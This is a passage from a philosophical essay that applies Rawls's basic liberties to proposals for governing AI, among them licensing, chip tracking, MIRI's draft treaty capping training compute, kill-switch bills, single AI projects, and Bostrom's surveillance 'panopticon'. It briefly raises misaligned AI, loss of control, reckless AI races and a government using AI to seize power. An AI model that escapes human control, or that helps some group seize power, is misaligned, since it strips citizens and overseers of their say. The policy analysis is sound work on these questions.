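The parties may use only well-established general facts, and Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI among the risks whose status experts still dispute. They base their argument on uncontroversial dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The argument could apply to AI that makes pandemics easier to engineer, but anyone who wants to extend it to loss of control over AI would first have to show that this danger is well established.

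### Self-respect, autocracy and reform

No one seems to have published a reply to the argument. The article appeared in July 2024, and its page at Lingnan University lists only two works that cite it. The objections Rawlsians would probably raise are still fairly clear, and Porter and Gibbons discuss several of them.

Self-respect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as crucial to Rawls's case for equal political rights, is the most important consideration Porter and Gibbons set aside. They suspect that his argument fails, but they don't try to refute it. They do say that unequal power needn't deny anyone's equal moral status. Judges have powers that other citizens lack, and nobody infers that those citizens are inferior.

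The comparison with judges works better for some systems than for others. A lottery for seats in the legislature gives everyone the same chance and insults nobody, but taking votes away from people who fail a test publicly labels their judgment as inadequate. If the people who fail are mostly poor or from one ethnic group, they will have good reason to feel despised. Concentrated control of AI would be worse in this respect than most epistocracies, because people outside the controlling group couldn't gain a say by studying for a test.

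As Porter and Gibbons say, the bad record of actual autocracies is weak evidence about a liberal system with unequal votes. A related debate shows why the distinction matters. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who deny that climate change could ever justify "authoritarian" emergency powers, partly on the grounds that such powers are inherently dangerous. Porter and Gibbons don't defend powers of that kind. But citizens have often used their votes to protect their other liberties, and citizens who began with unequal votes and full liberty of conscience could lose both the vote and that liberty. A party thinking about the worst case would worry about this, and a principle that condemns autocracy as unjust wouldn't reassure her much if citizens had lost the means to enforce it.

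Relying on untried systems also proves too much, because the same reasoning could justify removing other basic liberties. Porter and Gibbons need only claim that some system without equal votes *might* handle existential risk better, and the same could be true of a system without freedom of the press. They accept that the parties may have reason to reject other requirements of Rawls's principles if those also hinder the prevention of existential risk. A Rawlsian can fairly answer that somebody can always imagine a safer system, so the bare possibility of one isn't enough to remove a basic liberty.

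Democracies might also become safer through reform. Porter and Gibbons consider six proposals:

- constitutional protection for future generations
- an ombudsman to enforce it
- quotas for young legislators
- extra voting weight for the young
- a legislative chamber chosen by lot
- a chamber with a mandate to represent the young and future generations

They point out that the quotas and weighted votes would themselves violate equal political liberty. The remaining reforms might make politicians more farsighted without making voters better informed, and the result could be "ignorant and irrational long-termism." They think the last two proposals are the most promising because members of the proposed chambers could hear from experts and deliberate at length, but they expect the chambers to have mostly advisory powers.

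Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups can be wise even when their members aren't. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time, and with 100,001 voters it is almost always right. But if each has a 49 percent chance, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below 50 percent on many important issues, including existential risk. That worry is reasonable, but real voters copy one another rather than voting independently, so the theorem is a poor guide to elections whether voters fall above or below 50 percent.

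Porter and Gibbons ask whether reform would *always* minimize existential risk, a standard no known system would meet. The parties might sensibly keep a requirement that is sometimes suboptimal if it protects citizens against something worse, which is how Rawls argues for the rest of his first principle. Voters can also decide to give an advisory chamber real powers. One reason to keep ordinary citizens involved is what *Democratising Risk* calls "response risk", the danger that researchers who study existential risk might themselves recommend measures that do more harm than good. The paper recommends making judgments about risk more democratic.

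Experiments also take time. A city could try a lottocracy for ten years and compare its decisions with those of its neighbors. There may be time for one such trial before full automation if Erdil's median date is right, but not if the AI Futures Project is right. Comparison also requires several societies that remain free to govern themselves differently, and a body with sole control of advanced AI would have the power and a motive to stop them from doing so.

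## Which AI controls would restrict a basic liberty

Few proposals for controlling AI would create a body with sole control of it. Most would limit what anyone may build or let officials find out who holds the hardware. Some of these limits are very strict but don't take away any of the basic liberties on Rawls's list.

### Data centers and the list

Rawls includes personal property in his list of basic liberties, but not ownership of means of production or wide freedom of contract. People need some possessions of their own to be independent and respect themselves, but he doesn't think they need productive property to develop or use the two moral powers. For the same reason, he leaves out the socialist alternative, an equal right to take part in controlling the means of production.

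A data center full of AI chips is a means of production, so a company can't appeal to the priority of liberty to keep its chips or use them as it likes. Citizens can't appeal to it to demand seats on the company's board either, though they can demand an equal say in the laws that govern the company.

Under Rawls's general presumption against restricting conduct, a government still needs a good reason to limit what people do with computers, but that reason needn't concern liberty. Saving electricity might justify a mild limit. For a severe one, a government could use Druzin and colleagues' argument from precaution and the right to life, which doesn't depend on Rawls.

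### Licenses, chip tracking and training caps

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a very large model. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed this option in 2023. A draft bill that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 comes close to it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A milder bipartisan proposal, described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Congress could repeal either measure like any other law.

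Neither bill restricts a basic liberty just by stopping a company from selling a dangerous product. Overriding state laws takes a decision away from state voters but gives it to Congress, which they also elect. The danger is that officials could misuse their licensing power. A regulator that refused a license because a company's chatbot criticized the president would be restricting political speech.

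Chip tracking has moved further through Congress. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, so that smugglers can't divert them to China. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists three methods: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three such export measures into the annual defense bill. Negotiations continued in November.

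*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. That text covers exported chips and chips transferred within a foreign country, but not chips that an American firm keeps in the United States. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. The department can also act without a new statute. In November it issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Such rules usually take effect before the public has commented on them, which makes a legislature's power to overturn them more important.

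Requiring a chip in a warehouse to report its location would reveal very little about anyone's life. It would matter a great deal if a legislature extended the requirement to personal devices, because a phone's location would show which church its owner attends.

A cap on training would be much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Its main limits are:

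- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a new model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** a developer must disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** a developer needs no permission.
- **Further training of older models:** nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP.
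- **Hardware:** any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The limit on hardware makes the limits on training enforceable. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

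The treaty wouldn't require governments to take ownership of chips. Owners of large data centers could keep them under inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. A student with a gaming computer would notice no change. The treaty has no expiration date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, among other conditions. A country could withdraw after a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

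Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence nationally and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge*, adds that the ban would be permanent and the department would have Cabinet rank. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

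Caps like these seem harmless to the basic liberties as long as people can still use ordinary computers. How firmly Rawls's theory protects that use depends on how one reads his test for a basic liberty. *What Are Basic Liberties?* takes him to mean that a liberty is basic only if it is necessary for the full and informed use of the moral powers. The paper objects that this is too strict, since many people in Britain judged their government well before everyone had the vote. It considers a looser test, whether a liberty makes such judgment more likely, and then adds a requirement of political legitimacy to protect liberties such as satire.

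On the strict reading, even a ban on home computers might not restrict a basic liberty, because people formed opinions before computers existed. The reading based on likelihood gives a better answer, since most people now learn, publish and organize with computers. Neither reading seems to protect owning more than sixteen H100 chips.

### The argument that economic liberties are basic

The philosopher John Tomasi thinks Rawls's list of basic liberties is too narrow. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), he accepts that a liberty should be on the list because it helps people live as free and equal citizens, but argues that running a business can do this as well as joining a church can. One of his examples is a woman who works her way up to owning a pet-care shop, which is her main achievement and reflects what she thinks is worth doing. James Nickel had earlier argued that other liberties depend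 on economic ones. For instance, a congregation that can't buy a building or pay a printer has little freedom of religion.

Defenders of Rawls can reply that most people never own a business and still form and revise their aims. They can add that Rawls already protects the choice of occupation, since he holds that denying it violates the liberty of the person. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone needs productive property, but it doesn't fully answer the shop owner, who might reasonably point out that people who never go to church also form and revise their aims, yet freedom of religion is still a basic liberty.

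Tomasi's argument is weaker for AI data centers than for shops. A person can own a business, sign contracts and hire staff under every cap in MIRI's draft, but she can't train a model above a certain size. A few founders may have built their lives around training such models, and for them the loss is real. If economic liberties are basic, the cap has to meet Rawls's conditions for restricting a basic liberty. But it would leave everyone with the same smaller liberty, which is easier to justify than giving some people less liberty than others. Tomasi doesn't treat economic liberties as absolute either.

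Some legislators have written a similar view into law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Any state restriction on these must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This gives computing much more protection than Rawls does, since he doesn't list it among the basic liberties. But it is weaker than the protection he gives to the liberties he does list, because he allows them to be restricted only for the sake of liberty, and the act accepts other compelling interests. Preventing human extinction would surely count as one, so a cap on computing might survive if the state could show that nothing milder would work. The act also binds only Montana, and a federal cap would override it.

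### Who decides for everyone

Equal political liberty is at stake when a control gives a few people power that others can't share or take back. A single AI project is the clearest case. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a national program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. That program wouldn't forbid other projects. Under a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, a Multinational AGI Consortium of states would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work.

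A project like this has no natural end. If it succeeds, it will have the most powerful technology in the world, and someone will have to decide who commands it. An elected legislature that can fire the project's director and cut off its funding would preserve some political equality within one country. This would be much harder in a consortium, where a voter influences one government among many.

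Temporary emergency powers raise the same question. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The department could stop the model but couldn't run it, so this power is far less than a takeover, which would give the government the company's model, chips and staff.

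An emergency takeover of an AI company would resemble President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in April 1952, which he ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that June that he couldn't do it without authority from Congress, and the owners got their mills back. In Rawls's terms, the seizure didn't restrict the owners' basic liberties. The more serious wrong was that one man had taken a power that belonged to an elected legislature. Taking over an AI company would restrict a basic liberty, however, if the government forbade the engineers to quit, since that would deny them their choice of occupation.

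MIRI's treaty has a similar problem, even though it doesn't create a single project. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any amendment, which would then take effect immediately. Other countries could make recommendations, but the council could ignore them. Nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside those two countries, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. Even Americans would lose some control, because the council could tighten the treaty without another Senate vote.

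Rawls's first principle applies within a society and doesn't entitle Kenyans to a vote on American policy. Kenya's signature could also count as consent, but a small country would be signing under heavy pressure, because the draft denies AI chips to countries that stay out and lets members use force as a last resort against any country that tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can respond faster and that no treaty would work without these two countries. Both points are sensible, but they explain why the two countries need a veto, not why they should be able to amend the treaty by themselves.

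### Secret rules, searches and bans on discussion

Rawls includes the rule of law among the basic liberties, and in *A Theory of Justice* he says it requires laws that people can know in advance. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Research that was legal one day could therefore be a violation the next. A short grace period and a published notice would fix most of this problem. It is harder to fix when describing the forbidden method would teach people to use it, because officials would then be tempted to keep the rule secret.

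The draft treaty also lets either inspector withhold approval for a medium-sized training run. The company could not itself appeal under the treaty, since only governments can raise a dispute. If inspectors had to give reasons to a court, the limit would be just as strict and much less arbitrary.

Searches need similar care, since Rawls lists freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure among the basic liberties. Inspecting a declared data center is like inspecting a slaughterhouse, where the owner knows the rules and they apply to everyone in the business. Rehman wants inspections under the Chip Security Act to be random, so that nobody can move chips before the auditors arrive. Random checks of business premises seem acceptable and are probably fairer than checks based on an official's suspicions, but random checks of homes would need a separate justification.

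For undeclared sites, MIRI's draft requires credible information and the agreement of both council members, and it normally allows at most twenty such inspections a year in any country. These limits guard against searches without cause. But while inspectors wait for access, they may search every person and vehicle leaving the site, including a cleaner going home. American and Chinese officials may also interview researchers, so a scientist who had fled China could be questioned by the government she escaped. Her home country may send someone to watch, but the draft should give her the right to refuse. Monitoring the general public to find such people would affect many more liberties.

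Bans on discussion are the most serious of these restrictions. The draft treaty forbids countries to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and this covers teaching and publishing. Whether a government may suppress a technical method is a difficult question about scientific freedom. Political advocacy is a clearer case, because Rawls allows governments to punish it only in a constitutional crisis. Yet a government that read "encourage" broadly could prosecute a columnist for arguing that her country should leave the treaty and build superintelligence. A national law to carry out the treaty could avoid this by stating that anyone may criticize the limits, call for their repeal and campaign for candidates who promise it.

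Limits on hardware are hard to separate from limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² in a little over four years and escape monitoring. Eventually home computers would be enough. A government that wanted to leave research free might then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with research limits but takes no position on where those limits should be set. So a cap on computing power may restrict no basic liberty by itself, but keeping it effective for long could well require measures that do.

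### Strict control without concentrated control

A control is strict if it forbids a lot and officials enforce it reliably. Whether it is concentrated depends on who decides, so the two can vary separately:

| | Citizens can change the rules and replace the officials | A small group decides and outsiders can't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose limits** | Ordinary safety laws with few prohibitions | One company that has beaten its rivals and builds what it likes |
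| **Strict limits** | A ban that a legislature passes, applies to its own government and can repeal | A single project that forbids everyone else's work |

A sole controller could be reckless, which is a problem for the argument for concentrated control. A bigger problem is that a law might be able to stop dangerous training while citizens keep their votes. If so, defenders of concentrated control have to explain why citizens should give up their votes.

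Her best answer is that strict enforcement would concentrate power. To enforce a worldwide cap, officials need to know where the chips are, see what they are doing and be able to stop them. MIRI's draft allows devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely. If hospitals, banks and factories come to depend on AI, whoever controlled the switch could threaten almost any government. The technical body could also request copies of medium-sized models and would have to pass all its information to the United States and China. Most worrying, it could exempt activities it considered safe from the cap, subject to a council veto. If it exempted its own activities, a few people could gain a monopoly on work that is banned for everyone else.

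Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because, without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. If they are right, this is a strong reason to prefer their treaty to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that the treaty needs remote switches or broad exemptions.

Nuclear inspection hasn't concentrated power very much, which is some evidence that the two kinds of control can stay separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has never acquired a nuclear weapon or governed anyone. In the United States, two resident inspectors work at each commercial nuclear plant, and the owners keep their plants. But the IAEA can't force a country to obey. When inspection has failed, enforcement has depended on states that were already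 powerful, which imposed sanctions or dropped bombs. Several of these states kept their own nuclear weapons while forbidding other countries to have them.

The distinction therefore holds best when enforcers can stop dangerous work but can't do it themselves. Owners, courts and several governments could each hold part of the power to shut down a data center, and any exemption could require a public vote in a legislature. These checks would slow enforcement, which might let a cheater get through. The size of that risk depends on how quickly a secret project could succeed.

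Ending the cap could be harder than enforcing it. Scher and colleagues mention the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the limits. In that case, a treaty that had prevented anyone from having superintelligence would end by giving it to one organization, and citizens would need to decide beforehand who could overrule that organization.

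## Preventive surveillance against catastrophe by small groups

Inspectors can find a large data center without watching anybody at home. Finding one person who is preparing a mass killing with ordinary equipment is much harder, and some philosophers think a government could do it reliably only by watching everyone.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than careful policy.

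Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He can't explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. The US government might close the physics departments, but the banned students would speculate about the reason until one of them worked it out. After the first cities blew up, the police would raid homes, confiscate glass and batteries, and perhaps shoot people on the spot for having them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the other version, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

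The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
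- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of eight billion is 1.2 billion deaths, which is well short of an existential catastrophe, so anyone who uses his hypothesis to argue from extinction needs a further premise. He chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

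He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- In Type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably cause devastation. Easy nuclear weapons are the example.
- In Type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, as in a nuclear standoff where whoever strikes first survives.
- In Type 2b, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up, as it would if global warming were several times worse than it is.
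- In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who meant no harm cause devastation through bad luck.

Watching individuals mainly helps with Type 1, which in the case of AI means misuse by small groups. It doesn't stop a government from striking first, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their own people. He also puts a race to build superintelligent AI under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. So even a perfect system for watching private citizens would do little about reckless AI companies and nothing about a government that used AI to seize power.

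### The high-tech panopticon

Threats of punishment won't stop someone who is willing to die. Persuasion doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any of five tenfold ranges, from one person up to 100,000. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for these willing people, would cover only about 0.3 of one range (log₁₀ 2) out of the five, so it would prevent devastation in about 6 percent of cases. Bostrom's estimate is 5 to 10 percent.

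Bostrom concludes that a society facing a Type 1 vulnerability might need to catch people while they were still preparing, and he describes a "high-tech panopticon" that could do it. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer," who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

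He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

Bostrom says his argument gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't recommend them all things considered. He sees weighty reasons against them too and offers no judgment about the balance. He also leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. After he presented the idea in a TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran a story headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't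 exactly argue for mass surveillance" and spoke of "massive risks." He claimed that a general ability to survive black balls would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance.

Bostrom's conditional claim is strong, even with these sincere hedges. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, he writes, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. He adds that the hypothesis is compatible with one dominant superpower imposing the remedy on everyone else. That would concentrate control, though Bostrom says only that it would meet this particular need.

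### Huemer's intrusive state

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, reached a similar view in his blog post *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He first estimates that there will be 100 trillion future lives if humanity lasts another million years with a population of eight billion and a lifespan of 80 years. A decision that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means 100 million fewer future lives on average.

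He then argues that technology tends to become more potent, cheaper to use and no harder to misuse. A device that lets an amateur design a cute, long-lived kitten would also let her design a virus that spreads like COVID-19 and kills like AIDS. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. If each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in a given year, humanity's chance of surviving the year would be about *e*⁻⁸, or 0.03 percent.

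Huemer argues for "a pretty intrusive state," in which people might have to watch everyone at all times, and government officials most of all. He doesn't defend tyranny, despite his title, which he says he chose to attract clicks. He sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. His proposal is tentative, since he ends by asking readers for a better alternative.

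Rawls's ban on adding up liberties across people rules out appealing to the total number of future lives, but Huemer hardly needs that appeal. People alive now would also die in the catastrophe he describes, and each of them has a reason to want it prevented.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

One doubt is how many people want mass destruction. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or revenge on a particular enemy, and killing everyone would defeat their purpose. Those who want the world to end are probably fewer, and they may be less competent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he gives no data for the figure. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. So some people are willing,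 and even a few could cause a catastrophe if the technology were easy enough.

The number may also depend on how governments behave. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who would welcome the end of civilization. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slid into totalitarianism, it could create more of the people it was meant to catch, so more surveillance may not always mean less danger. A novel is weak evidence for how often totalitarian rule has this effect, and Ćirković calls for research on it.

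He also suggests mapping possible technologies, somewhat like the "tech trees" in computer games, so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid them. He offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals, not as criticisms. However, a detailed map of unbuilt weapons would be very useful to an attacker, and Bostrom warns that work on assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

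Targeted controls are the most obvious alternative to watching everyone, and Bostrom recommends several. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers. They could also let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Bostrom and Huemer both doubt that these controls would be enough, because nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance and some might need only common materials.

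Open societies may also be better at finding defenses. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and a germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't cope with it. Scientists who can publish freely are more likely to develop vaccines and notice an outbreak early. A government that suppressed risky research might slow this work as much as it slowed attackers.

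Huemer replies that destroying is usually cheaper than protecting. He cites Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, who told the Soviets that America would answer a missile defense system by building more missiles. Missile defense is an imperfect comparison for disease, since clean indoor air would protect people against many airborne germs at once. But an attacker may need to succeed only once against a defense that has to reach billions of people, so freedom to invent doesn't guarantee that the vaccine comes first.

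The most serious objection is that somebody could capture the system. Its operators would know about every opposition meeting and every officer who had doubts, so a would-be dictator who controlled it could stop resistance before it began. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow political progress again. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but urges extreme hesitation about accepting such a regime, and suspects there are other solutions.

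### Eight million false alarms

Even an honest operator would have trouble telling plotters from everyone else, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that tags monitor eight billion people, that one person in ten million is plotting mass murder, and that in a year the software flags every plotter along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 800 plotters and about eight million innocent people, or about 10,000 for every plotter.

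Bostrom suggests that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach even that ratio in this example, the software would have to make one-hundredth as many mistakes, and 80,000 innocent people would still go to prison.

An alarm needn't lead to prison, because in the panopticon an officer looks at the recording first. If officers correctly cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and passed on 90 percent of the plotters, 80,000 innocent people and 720 plotters would remain. The ratio would be much better, about 111 to one, but the officers would have let 80 plotters go.

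If one attacker could kill billions, the system might have to catch every plotter. If it had a 99 percent chance of catching each of the 800 plotters independently, its chance of catching them all would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of catching them all, it would need about a 99.987 percent chance of catching each one. Its designers could get closer to that rate by making the software react to weaker signs, but it would then raise many more than eight million false alarms. A defender of the panopticon can fairly reply that a less thorough system would miss even more plotters. But the risk of missing plotters is also a reason to spend the trillion dollars on making attacks harder to carry out or easier to survive.

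The false alarms would fall unevenly, as wrongful suspicion did after 2001. Microbiologists, chemists and members of unpopular religions would probably have to explain themselves far more often than most people.

### Basic liberties under constant monitoring

Privacy isn't on Rawls's list of basic liberties. A defender could therefore say that the tag restricts no basic liberty, since people could still worship, meet, argue and vote as they liked. She could add that the rule is the same for everyone, like a speed limit.

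But the tag would affect almost every liberty on the list. It would record a believer's confession to her priest and a small party's plans for defeating the government. Unless voters could take it off in the booth, it would end the secret ballot. Officials would also be searching everyone without suspicion, which bears on the rule of law, and requiring people to wear the device on their bodies, which bears on the integrity of the person.

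The central range of liberty of conscience includes the internal life of religious associations, and it is hard to see how a congregation could have one if the police attended every meeting. People also revise their aims by trying out thoughts they may later drop. A young man who is losing his faith might discuss it with one friend for a year before he tells his family, but he may never begin that conversation if he has to assume that an official could replay it.

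There is some evidence that people hold back when they think they are being watched. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the news. Views fell by at least a fifth, although reading the articles was legal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for words that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

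In an experiment on speech, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants of government monitoring and then showed them an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. The reminder made participants less willing to give their opinion if they considered the monitoring justified and thought most Americans disagreed with them. Surveillance can therefore inhibit speech even among people who support it.

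These studies don't measure anything as extreme as a freedom tag. The Wikipedia and Google comparisons could partly reflect changes in the news, and people may get used to being watched, as many have with street cameras. But the agency's programs were remote and most people never noticed them, so a tag could have a stronger effect. Bostrom suggests that good surveillance might help people trust one another, but the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found that people in East German counties with more secret police informants were less trusting long after the regime had fallen. Those informants were colleagues and neighbors, though, so surveillance by machines might damage friendships less.

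Compulsory, constant monitoring therefore seems to intrude on the central range of several basic liberties, so anyone defending it has to rely on Rawls's exception. Rawls's example of the harsh firearms law gives that defense some support. If everyone knew that a battery and a piece of glass could destroy a city, a representative citizen might well accept the tag, provided that officials and legislators also wore it.

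The case for preventive surveillance fails for now because governments haven't exhausted less restrictive measures. They can monitor suppliers and laboratories before they monitor people's homes. There is also no public evidence of a technology that would make these measures useless. The possibility that someone will one day invent a catastrophic technology doesn't meet Rawls's standard of evidence.

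Bostrom's best reply is that the panopticon would take years to build, while a threat could leave only hours or days to respond. A blogger might, for example, explain how to turn a published result into a weapon. He suggests that governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. This would spare people much of the daily loss of liberty, but he admits that it would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism," in which a new ruler only has to switch it on. Under Rawls's test for law enforcement agencies, a defender of this plan would have to show that the added risk was smaller than the loss of liberty she expected it to prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

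Better design might change the comparison. Bostrom describes a system that works only if several independent bodies agree and that shows each official only what she needs. Nielsen asks whether engineers could develop "provably beneficial surveillance," with strong guarantees that it protects existing liberties and detects only catastrophic threats. He notes that surveillance agencies have rarely had much outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements. Such designs are worth trying, especially for narrow systems. With a universal system, citizens would have to trust that nobody had secretly changed the software, and anyone who discovered a change would be under surveillance themselves.

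### Cheaper attacks and cheaper monitoring

AI could strengthen the argument for surveillance by making attacks easier. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, an attack takes a team of five semi-skilled people a year of work. Recruiting four partners is risky for a plotter because any of them might talk. If an AI system could do their share, a plotter could work alone, and the police would lose one of their best sources of information. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization so vulnerable. That is only his judgment, and AI is improving quickly.

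AI also makes monitoring cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people and still couldn't listen to everyone. At the same ratio, a worldwide force would need about 45 million employees. Software that understands speech and video removes this limit, and it also replaces employees who might have refused an order. Bostrom told Gulan Media that people might misuse AI either to create weapons of mass destruction or to run totalitarian regimes. A universal monitoring system would reduce the danger from weapons, but it would also build much of what a totalitarian regime requires.

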